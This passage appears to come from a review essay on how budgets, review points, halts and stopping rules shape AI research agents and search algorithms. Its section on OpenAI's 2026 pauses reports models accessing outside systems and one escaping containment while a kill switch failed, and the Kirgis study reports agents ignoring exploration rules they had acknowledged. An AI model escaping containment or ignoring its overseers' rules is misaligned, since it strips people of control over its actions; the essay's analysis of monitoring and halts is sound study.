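Du and Chung tested Station on the research questions of three published papers, with the findings withheld and internet access disabled. Station's reports recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent version of OpenAI's Codex and 14.4% to 20.6% for the second version of The AI Scientist. These systems differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure how much reviews contribute.

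Removing the reviews gives better evidence of their effect. Without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station's recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Du and Chung removed both at once, in three runs, and leave separate tests to future work, so it is unclear whether commitment, self-assessment or the combination made the difference. The average project also shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5, which is consistent with the commitment rule having an effect. In support of Meta Reflection, Du and Chung report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of 92 assessments. But the Supervisor was already keeping agents on their existing direction, so many would probably have done this anyway.

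Commitment also keeps agents working on poor ideas. One of the original planning paper's authors rated the 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. The Supervisor is instructed to approve most first proposals and then enforce them, so it does little to filter out weak ideas. A stricter review of proposals would take little effort compared with 60 ticks of work, although Station's own models may not be good judges of which ideas are worthwhile.

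Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100 and 62.7% by tick 300. A review at tick 100 with the power to stop the run could have saved about two thirds of the ticks. But the agents and the Supervisor had no score to show that progress had levelled off. Du and Chung could see this only because they had the original papers.

### Measurements that change no decision

A review is worth paying for only if its result could change what happens next. If a $50 review has a 10% chance of changing the decision, the change must save at least $500 on average to cover its cost. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), for example, agents had plenty of measurements but hardly used them.

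SlowLab simulates a year in a greenhouse with four compartments. An agent chooses settings such as temperature and lighting for each crop, which takes 180 days to grow. After planting, the agent can only let a crop continue or destroy it, and it learns the crop's profit only when the crop is finished. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings, which the benchmark scores in weather the agent has not seen. Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 simulated sites. After the first planting, each campaign split into two branches, one where the model could read sensors as the crops grew and one where it saw only the totals for finished crops.

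The sensor readings did not help. The recommended settings earned between 0.30 and 0.76 euros less per square metre with the readings than without them, differences small enough to be due to chance. In 94% to 100% of the branches with sensors, the models planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so no reading could influence the next planting. The models destroyed a growing crop in only one campaign. In about half of the paired branches, the later crops went into the same compartments on the same days whether or not the model had sensor access.

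The rules allowed planting until day 183, so the models could instead have left some compartments empty and filled them at mid-season, once the first crops had produced some readings. A conventional optimisation program did this, using a prediction of the growing crops' profits, but sensor access did not help it either. This suggests that the readings had little value in this task and that the totals from finished crops contained most of the useful information, so the models probably lost little by ignoring the sensors.

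Ding and Feng studied a simulation that they did not calibrate to a real greenhouse, and stronger models might plan differently. Still, anyone who sets a review point can apply the same test beforehand by writing down the decision each reading would lead to. If every reading leads to "continue", they can drop the review.

### Reviews by people

The main limit on human review is attention. In *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist*, Seong, Kim and Ahn (2026) searched for a model that predicts how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Their system tested hundreds of candidates, up to eight at a time, and one agent, the orchestrator, ran the search. People communicated only with the orchestrator, which included their requests in its instructions for the next candidates, and the search did not have to stop for them.

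The project had three stages. The first gave each candidate two hours of training and ran until scores stopped improving. The second kept the winning approach and allowed 12 hours per candidate. The third kept the trained model and improved only the way it generates crystals. The search did not return to earlier stages, so the two-hour limit worked against approaches that improve slowly at first, as Seong and colleagues acknowledge.

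The agent found the winning approach by itself, at candidate 18, by borrowing a method from image generation. People intervened briefly and infrequently, and the agent worked out how to do what they asked. At candidate 340, a person pointed out that the model placed atoms on a coarse grid and asked the agent to recover the lost precision. Later, a person noted that the model's samples for one chemical composition missed some of its possible crystal structures, and asked for samples that covered more of them.

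The final model recovered 79.06% of known structures on the main test, compared with 70.87% for the best earlier method. Without the more varied sampling, it recovered 75.50%. Without the precision correction, it recovered 78.70% and placed atoms less accurately. One sentence from a person therefore improved recovery by up to 3.6 percentage points. The agent might eventually have found the same improvement alone, but Seong and colleagues did not run an unattended search for comparison.

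They call human attention a bottleneck because a single search produces far more code, logs and plots than a scientist can read. They propose that the system keep a short summary of what it has tried, why each idea worked or failed, and which decisions need human judgement. By Young's formula, a summary that cut the cost of a review from $50 to $12.50 would make it worthwhile to review twice as often.

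In the spectroscopy project, an orchestrator proposed milestones, collected the specialists' results and consulted the researchers whenever a concern required a scientific or editorial decision. Consulting researchers only when needed takes less of their attention, but they won't hear about problems that the orchestrator doesn't recognise, so a few scheduled reviews are a sensible addition.

### Pauses and halts at OpenAI

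Reviews matter more when a fault can cause damage outside the search. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused the training of its most advanced models for this reason. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.

The first pause came in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety during the pause.

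The second pause began after a research model gained limited internet access. It covered both training and evaluation and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed in this incident, which is a good reason to test any halt mechanism before relying on it.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The run would wait until somebody had made the case for continuing, whereas most searches continue by default if the reviewer is busy or undecided.

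In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

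The 35 seconds are measured from the halt order, so they exclude the time taken to notice the problem. If a person reviewed a run every 14 hours, a fault would last seven hours on average before anyone could order a halt. Periodic reviews are therefore enough for a search that can only waste money, but a search that could damage other systems also needs a sandbox and continuous automatic monitoring.

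### What an interruption costs

A review costs more if the search has to wait for it. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example takes 10 hours to reply, and the rented machines cost $20 an hour even when idle. Waiting adds $200 to a $50 review. By the time of the review, there is about a 30% chance that the search has gone astray, so letting it continue wastes about $75 on average. If only money is at risk, it is cheaper to let the search run during the review.

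Halting makes sense when

p × D > C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, D is the damage that a halt would prevent, and C is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a large cluster costs $10,000 an hour and an investigation takes six hours. If 2% of alarms are real, a halt is worth its $60,000 cost only if a real fault would do more than $3 million in damage. For a search on a single GPU at $2 an hour, the same halt costs $12, and the threshold is $600. Small searches can therefore afford to stop at almost any alarm, while large ones benefit from more accurate alarms.

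For OpenAI, C includes lost competitive ground as well as idle machines. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind its rivals. It therefore wants several labs to adopt the same thresholds, which would reduce the disadvantage of pausing for each of them. The damage prevented is harder to estimate, since no one can observe what would have happened without a successful halt.

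How much an interruption wastes also depends on its timing. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint with little loss, but a crop in SlowLab cannot pause, and destroying it on day 90 wastes half a season. For trials like these, the best time for a review is just before the next trial starts.

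## How AI research agents use the budgets they are given

A cap matters only if the search would otherwise run past it. A loop like autoresearch would, because it keeps starting new trials. But an agent that decides when its work is finished may stop long before it reaches the cap, in which case a larger budget would have no effect.

### Two research questions and $3,000

The most detailed study of how agents use their budgets is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS and gave each one to an agent. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate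 on new data. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each started with a five-day deadline, $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, and internet access. When the agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated as weak rejects, Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours.

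The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that the evidence did not support, and to dense writing. The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own rented GPU machines.

The persona agent spent just over a third of its model credits, and the tabular agent spent about 41% (roughly $1,230). Both could check their spending and remaining time at any point, and according to the logs they did so often. Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use what was left. One agent nevertheless declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

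Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from people, who work more slowly. A person with three hours left might reasonably stop, but an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in that time. Agents also stop early on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which they train small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped.

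### Settling on an idea too soon

Leaving credits unspent probably did less harm than ending exploration early. The persona agent set aside 42 hours to compare three methods. A quick test of the first gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

Within 14 hours, the tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected them all based on small experiments on artificially altered data. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never changed direction again. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

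After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues added a gate that kept the agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a subagent (another model instance working for the main agent) could open it early by rating the exploration as sufficient. The 48-hour minimum therefore depended on a model's judgement of whether there had been enough exploration, and that kind of judgement had already failed in the pilots.

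When reviews were bad, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of going back to exploring. A subagent that saw only the finished PDF reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents had the money to give the question to a fresh subagent with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

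### A second model that overspent

To check whether the harness was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same time and credits. They added an outer loop that checked the budgets whenever the agent stopped. If every budget had some left, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and the loop sent the agent back to work.

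The agent used up its $3,000 in credits in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent roughly $60 an hour, when about $21 an hour would have made the credits last the full six days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, began to test a candidate at larger scale only after most of the credits were gone, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its paper again had no novel contribution and experiments too small to support its conclusions, although the agent found and used a real dataset whose distribution had shifted.

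The cap ended the search in this run, but at a bad moment. The agent probably used its whole budget because the outer loop gave it no way to finish early. The loop doesn't explain why the agent used the budget so quickly, which could be due to the model, the harness or both.

### How far to trust the study

The study covers only two questions, with one main run on each. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the tabular agent towards its negative claim. A bug in OpenClaw reset that agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, erasing some context each time. An agent that loses context may also lose track of its plan, but the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets.

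Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that this doubt could influence their work and say they would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future evaluations. The findings on spending and timing come from logs, so they depend much less on opinion than the grades do. The study cannot show whether the same agents would have written better papers if they had explored for longer.

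### What a larger budget buys

Getting an agent to spend more makes sense only if the extra money or time improves the result. In an early test, people made better use of long time budgets than agents did. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) compared human experts with AI models from 2024 on the same machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

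Newer agents gain more from larger budgets when the task has a clear score. FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published in October 2026, gives agents 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, reports the results for the smallest and largest budgets, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds a score for the $50 budget.

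| | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | not given | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | not given | 29.6 |

Each doubling of the budget added about three points to Opus 5.5's score but only about one to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Even Opus 5.5 gained much less per dollar as its budget grew. Raising the budget from $10 to $50 added 7.0 points, while raising it from $50 to $200 added 6.4. The human researcher did better with $10 than Opus 5.5 did with $50.

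Faster hardware doesn't help an agent that plans experiments too small to need it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers, none of which reached the standard of a top conference. They then had one agent, Codex, repeat the projects in eight fields on much faster GPUs. The average score its papers received from reviewers who could inspect the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that compute is not the bottleneck. That conclusion is reasonable for Codex, which planned an average of only 5.7 experiments per project, but they did not test the other two agents on the faster GPUs.

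The three agents also differed in how long they worked. A paper counts as underpowered here if its experiments are too limited, for example if they use only one small dataset or one random seed.

| Agent | Hours per project | Experiments planned | Underpowered papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13.0 | 10.6 | 26% |
| Codex | 6.8 | 5.7 | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.1 | 13.2 | 82% |

The agent that worked longest had the fewest underpowered papers, but the table compares three different models, so it doesn't prove that longer work makes experiments more thorough. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time, which shows that a long plan isn't a sign of thorough work.

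Agents may make little progress on a large budget even when they have a clear score to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Results at one budget may also be a poor guide to results at another. Bespoke Labs ran agents for 24 hours on 29 research tasks and found that the ranking of the models changed with the time allowed.

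### Showing the agent its balance

The simplest way to make an agent respond to its budget is to put the remaining amount in its prompt, as the BATS system does for agents that use search tools. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) object in *Spend Less, Reason Better* that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself and cannot step in when one line of reasoning is failing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had the same weakness, since they often checked their balance but rarely changed what they did as a result.

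The alternative is to have the harness change the search as the budget falls. Li and colleagues built such a system for questions whose answers require facts from several documents. It explores a tree in which each node is a partial line of reasoning, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a node at random, with better odds for nodes of higher value.
2. Have the model take one more step from there, such as a search for a document.
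3. Have the same model judge how much this step added, and add that amount to the node's value to get the value of the new node.
4. If the new value passes a threshold, write an answer. If the step added nothing, try a different direction next. Otherwise, continue deeper.

The critic in step 3 judges only the latest step because language models tend to be overconfident when they rate their own work as a whole. The budget enters in step 1. Let r be the share of the budget that remains, using whichever is lower of the share of tokens and the share of tool calls. The chance of picking node i, which has value Vᵢ, is

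Vᵢ^(1/r) / Σ Vⱼ^(1/r),

where the sum runs over all nodes that the search could extend.

Suppose one of two nodes is worth twice as much as the other. With the full budget left, the search picks the better node 67% of the time. This rises to 80% with half the budget left, 94% with a quarter and 99.9% with a tenth. The search therefore shifts gradually from exploring to favoring the best nodes, without anyone having to choose when to switch.

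The system also reserves part of its budget for writing an answer. If the model has no answer when the tool calls run out or the remaining tokens fall below a set share, it must write one from the most valuable unfinished line of reasoning.

Li and colleagues compared the tree search with running separate attempts until the budget ran out and taking a majority vote. With the model GPT-OSS-20B and at most five tool calls, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions exactly right, against 19.4% for voting. Voting needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. The next table shows what each part of the tree search contributed with ten calls.

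| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts and a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search, nodes picked at random | 21.5% |
| With the critic's values | 30.9% |
| With the values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Unguided tree search did worse than voting because it spread a small budget over too many branches. The budget rule added almost eight points, a large gain for such a simple formula. The gain may not carry over to research, where the model would have to judge whether an experiment brought it closer to a discovery. Li and colleagues prove that a large enough budget almost certainly leads to an answer, but they assume there is a path on which every step makes measurable progress. There may be no such path when a search depends on stepping stones that don't look like progress at the time.

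### Giving less credit to expensive progress

*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CostAda, which applies the same idea to program search and also accounts for the cost of each trial. CostAda is designed for searches that keep several populations of programs. In one of the paper's tasks, the cost of a step varied four- to sixfold within a single run, depending on factors such as prompt length and the number of retries.

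A search program that ignores differences in the cost of trials can provably waste much of its budget. Suppose every trial improves the best score by the same amount, but trials cost $1 in one of ten populations and $10 in the other nine. A program that looks only at scores cannot tell which population is cheap. If the cheap one happens to be the one it tries least, the program achieves at most about 20% of the possible progress with a large budget. A program that tries each population once and then follows the best gain per dollar achieves nearly all of it.

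After each trial, CostAda calculates a credit for the population that produced the candidate:

credit = (λ × g + (1 − λ) × δ) / (1 + λ × log(1 + c)).

Here g is the improvement over the incumbent, δ is the improvement over that population's own best, and c is the trial's cost as a multiple of a typical call. The weight λ is the share of the budget already spent, with a minimum value in the denominator so that cost always counts. A population earns credit for developing its own ideas early in the search and mainly for beating the incumbent near the end.

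Suppose two trials both raise the incumbent and their population's best by 0.03, but one costs as much as a typical call and the other costs six times as much. With half the budget spent, the cheaper trial gets a credit of 0.022 and the other gets 0.015. With 90% spent, the credits are 0.018 and 0.011. The logarithm keeps the penalty for higher cost quite mild. If credit were gain per dollar, the cheaper trial would get six times as much as the other.

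CostAda uses a running average of these credits, together with the remaining budget, to control three parts of the search:

1. Within a population, it samples more widely when recent credit is low, and more narrowly as the budget runs down.
2. To choose the next population, it adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried to their recent record of improving the incumbent at low cost. The bonus shrinks to zero as the money runs out.
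3. When progress stalls, or recent spending has brought little, it can pay for an extra model call that suggests new tactics. It does so only if the remaining budget covers both that call and some trials of the tactics.

The last condition avoids the mistake of the GPT-5.6 agent, which explored until it had too little budget left to develop what it found. In one run on a signal-processing task, poor returns triggered a call for new tactics earlier than the ordinary stagnation rule would have. Those tactics produced the run's largest gain, after about 36% of the budget had been used.

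Zhang and colleagues tested CostAda on eight tasks with two language models, giving each run $1 or $5 depending on the model. On all 16 combinations of task and model, CostAda had a better average final score than AdaEvolve and EvoX, two of the strategies in the IBM study. On 13 of them, it needed at most half the budget to match the better of their final scores. Some leads are tiny, such as 4.42 against 4.44 on a problem about spacing out points, and each average covers only three runs. In the IBM study, the ranking of AdaEvolve and EvoX changed with the number of runs, so the narrow leads could easily disappear.

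The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time, using the model GLM-5. Each figure is the best score so far, averaged over the course of spending, so earlier progress gives a higher figure.

| Version | Circle packing | Heilbronn problem | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CostAda | 0.952 | 0.783 | 0.655 |
| Ignores cost in credits | 0.905 | 0.465 | 0.636 |
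| Ignores remaining budget in credits and exploration | 0.916 | 0.407 | 0.615 |
| Buys tactics without checking affordability or recent returns | 0.848 | 0.449 | 0.629 |

Every part helped on all three tasks, though the effect was large only on the Heilbronn problem.

Stating the true budget at the start also helped. In 14 of 16 comparisons, searches given a $0.50 budget did at least as well as searches given $1 had done by the time they had spent $0.50. An unexpected extension therefore helps less than the same time or money promised in advance, which may partly explain why the extra 24 hours did so little for the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

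Neither system replaces a cap enforced from outside. In the CostAda experiments, for example, a run ended only after a trial had brought its total to or past the budget.

### When a maximum needs a minimum

CostAda does not need a minimum on total effort, because its program keeps requesting trials until the money runs out. A minimum is useful when the agent can end its own exploration and has no reliable score to show that it is stopping too soon. Some stopping rules for Bayesian optimisation already include a minimum. Xie and colleagues, for example, recommend 20 trials.

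The choice of unit matters as much for a minimum as for a cap. An agent can meet a minimum number of hours by waiting or by polishing its text. The GPT-5.6 agent would have met any minimum on spending. Even a minimum number of directions would not have helped with the tabular question, because the agent tried six and tested all of them badly.

It is better to set a minimum on the evidence needed to drop an idea. Suppose one idea in ten works and improves results by half a standard deviation. A test with 168 observations detects that improvement 90% of the time, while a test with 20 detects it only about a fifth of the time. An idea that fails the large test has about a 1% chance of working, but one that fails the small test still has about a 9% chance. That is close to the original 10%, so failing the small test is little reason to abandon the idea.

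For the tabular question, the rule might have required the agent to test at least three approaches on several real datasets, with enough examples to detect a useful effect, before it started writing. The harness or a person should check that the agent complies, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run and later ignored them. Station's 60-tick commitment also relies on somebody other than the working agent to enforce it.

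Exploration needs a maximum too. A team with $3,000 could limit exploration to $1,500 and reserve $1,000 for testing the best idea at full scale and $500 for writing and revision. The evidence rule would have kept the persona agent from settling after five hours, and the $1,500 limit would have stopped the GPT-5.6 agent from spending most of its credits on hypotheses.

Requiring an agent to spend a minimum amount wastes money when an evaluator can show exactly and in seconds that a construction fails. The agent should also be free to report that it found nothing once it has met the minimum, or it may produce a weak paper just to finish.

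It is still unknown whether a minimum would lead to better research. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have led their agents to a positive result, because the agents' ideas narrowed after each failure. If that is right, a minimum would mainly prevent false negative claims, such as the one about the detector.

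## What limits do to the chance of a novel solution

Patience rules, early cuts and stagnation signals all rely on the score improving while a search is on its way to a good solution. Learning curves that cross are a mild exception, because the better candidate trails for a while but still improves. In an open-ended search, the only route to a solution may pass through candidates that score worse than the best one found so far.

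### Deceptive objectives

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare this problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they have to push them further in first to get free. They call an objective deceptive if following it is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time, and they call the intermediate candidates that do lead there stepping stones. The more ambitious the goal, they argue, the harder it is to write a score that rewards its stepping stones.

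Their best-known test uses a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm evolved small neural networks to steer the robot, which could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version scored each network by how close to the goal its robot finished, so dead ends near the goal scored well, while the open route passed through places that scored badly.

The other version, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where no earlier robot had. The novelty of a candidate x is

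ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over its k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were unusual when they appeared. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores (4 + 9 + 16) / 3, or about 10. One that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores about 642, even in the corner farthest from the goal.

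| Maze | Runs of each kind | Solved by novelty search | Solved by distance to the goal | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not given |

Novelty search and the distance score both always succeeded on the medium maze, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, while the distance score needed 56,334. On the hard maze, the distance score did no better than selecting parents at random.

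Search guided by the distance score did poorly because of how it chose which candidates to build on, and a larger budget would not have fixed that. Each run could use 250,000 evaluations, but little changed after the first 75,000, so a patience rule would have saved most of the compute with almost no effect on the results. A tight limit would have reduced novelty search's chance of success much more. Its successful runs on the hard maze took 35,109 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236, so a cap at the average would probably have cut off a third or more of them.

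Novelty search used the goal only to decide when to stop. The program checked whether each robot had reached it and ended the run when one had. An objective can therefore be a good stopping test even when it would guide the search badly.

Later experiments used harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 100 runs of each method on two of them. Search by distance never solved either. Novelty search solved the easier one 85 times and the harder one 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, solved them 99 and 67 times.

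### Where novelty search fails

In the last row of the table, the maze was missing two outer walls, so a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside. This gave the search no information about the maze. A search over programs can have the same problem, because a program can differ from earlier ones in endless useless ways. One remedy Lehman and Stanley suggest is to reward novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard.

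The chance of a solution also depends on how difference is measured. When Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. This measure does not distinguish a robot in a nearby dead end from one at the same distance on the open route. A coarse measure does less harm if it groups similar candidates together. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares and counting only the square where a robot finished roughly tripled the time to a solution, and most finer grids did not increase it.

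Novelty search also doesn't refine the solutions it finds. Lehman and Stanley propose passing its most promising results to an ordinary objective-based search, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a path-planning problem, so the success rates are weak evidence about other tasks. Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage on a second task, controlling a two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance walked.

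*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) questions whether deceptive problems need a reward for novelty. It splits the maze into regions and treats the reward earned in each region as a separate objective. Lexicase selection then picks each parent by going through the objectives in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. With 16 or 64 objectives, this beat MAP-Elites, a method that maintains an archive of different solutions. A robot that does well in a region few others reach can become a parent even if its total score is poor, so the method preserves variety without measuring it. But the method requires knowing how to split the objective, which is much easier for a maze than for an open research question.

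### Stepping stones in machine-learning research

A research agent can discard an idea that could have led to a better one, only because its first implementation was bad. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* that a score reflects both the merit of an idea and the quality of its code. An untuned Transformer may score below a well-tuned older network, and a search that follows scores will then keep refining the older network.

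In one task, an agent had to train a network to find its way through mazes it could only partly see. Searches that selected by score proposed giving the network a memory, which is the basis of the best human solution, but dropped the idea when early training was unstable.

Their own system, ARTS, has a language model read the code, logs and training curves of earlier experiments before it chooses which one to build on. In one example, it picks an experiment that scored 0.10 because the network had trained too briefly, and the next version scores 0.55, the best so far. On the maze task, ARTS scored 51.2, while three other systems scored 36.4 to 46.8 and the best human result was 52.5. ARTS also beat those systems on 16 of 22 tasks, although with only three runs per task.

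One FunSearch result looked minor but led to further progress. A program it found built an admissible set that raised a lower bound in the cap set problem from 2.2180 to 2.2184. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated its inputs symmetrically. Restricting later searches to symmetric sets let them construct much larger ones and improve the bound further. A rule that ignored tiny gains in the bound would have counted the first result as no progress.

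### Patience when advances build on each other

Suppose an advance has a 1 in 500 chance on each trial, and nothing else raises the score. The chance that k trials in a row bring no advance is

(1 − 1/500)^k.

With a patience of 200 trials, the run therefore stops before the advance 67% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for a patience of 1,500.

The difference grows when a solution needs several advances in a row, because the count starts again after each one. In the next table, the solution needs three advances and every new run starts from scratch.

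| Patience | Chance of one advance in time | Chance of all three | Average trials per run | Average trials per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 4% | 237 | 6,600 |
| 500 | 63% | 25% | 643 | 2,540 |
| 1,500 | 95% | 86% | 1,356 | 1,580 |

The impatient search uses the fewest trials per run but the most per solution, because it repeatedly makes a first or second advance and then discards it. If each new run could start from the last advance, the search in every row would need about 1,500 trials per solution, which is another reason to save the state of a search before stopping it.

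This example favours patience because the next advance is always possible. If half of all runs instead start from a dead end and can never advance, the best patience is about 1,250 trials. Each solution then takes roughly 3,250 trials on average, and any patience from 1,000 to 1,500 gives nearly the same result. Even if nine runs in ten start from a dead end, the best patience falls only to about 1,000 trials, which is twice the average wait for an advance.

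Nobody knows the average wait beforehand. If each attempt had a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing an advance, a patience of 1,500 attempts would end the run before the first advance 74% of the time. Once a search has produced a few advances, the longest gap between them can guide the choice of patience, with some allowance for later advances being harder to find.

### How many runs a rare result needs

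FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, up from an earlier record of 496, in only 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, a search needs 104 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $800 to $1,400 per run, they would cost about $83,000 to $146,000. A team that stopped after ten runs would have had a 75% chance of missing the record.

Four successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 7%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 40 to 380. Someone planning a search for an unknown record has even less information, because they cannot estimate a success rate until the first success.

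More trials help only if the search can produce the solution. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a version of FunSearch that replaced the language model with random edits to programs. On the admissible-set problem, the version with a language model found a full set after about two million programs. The random version's runs levelled off well short of a full set, even after more than 50 million programs, so stopping them early would have been right.

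### Evidence for fast, focused search

The best evidence against long, wide exploration comes from the 324 runs of FML-bench, in which Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same language model and 100 steps per run. The second version of The AI Scientist had the highest average improvement, 0.193, where 1 is roughly the distance from the worst to the best possible score. Autoresearch, which simply keeps any change that raises the score, came second with 0.192.

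Zou and colleagues measured exploration with a model that turns each version of the code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with final performance. It also splits the tasks into a "dense" half, where a small change in the code tended to bring a large gain, and a "sparse" half. A dagger marks a p-value below 0.05.

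| Measure | All tasks | Dense half | Sparse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29† | −0.44† | 0.02 |
| Share of the gain made after step 50 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.24† |
| Greatest distance from the starting code | 0.12† | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Number of directions explored | −0.14† | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Variety of solutions | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

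Across all tasks, runs that improved early, moved far from the starting code and kept to few directions tended to finish higher. Neither the variety of solutions nor the number of tokens made a measurable difference.

The result for early improvement is the most solid, but it holds only on the dense half. On the sparse half, a run's first improvement was unrelated to its final score, so stopping runs that started slowly would have been no better than stopping runs at random. Runs that made more of their gains late did better, but this is partly automatic, because a late gain also raises the final score.

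The evidence for focus is much weaker. Zou and colleagues tested 12 measures, and neither the correlation for distance nor the one for number of directions would be significant after correction for 12 tests. Neither is significant within each half, either. Most agents moved farther and kept to fewer directions on the dense tasks, where improvements were larger anyway, so the overall correlations may reflect differences between tasks rather than between ways of searching.

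The agents themselves differed in a way that fits the split.

| Agent | Average improvement, dense half | Average improvement, sparse half |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.349 | 0.035 |
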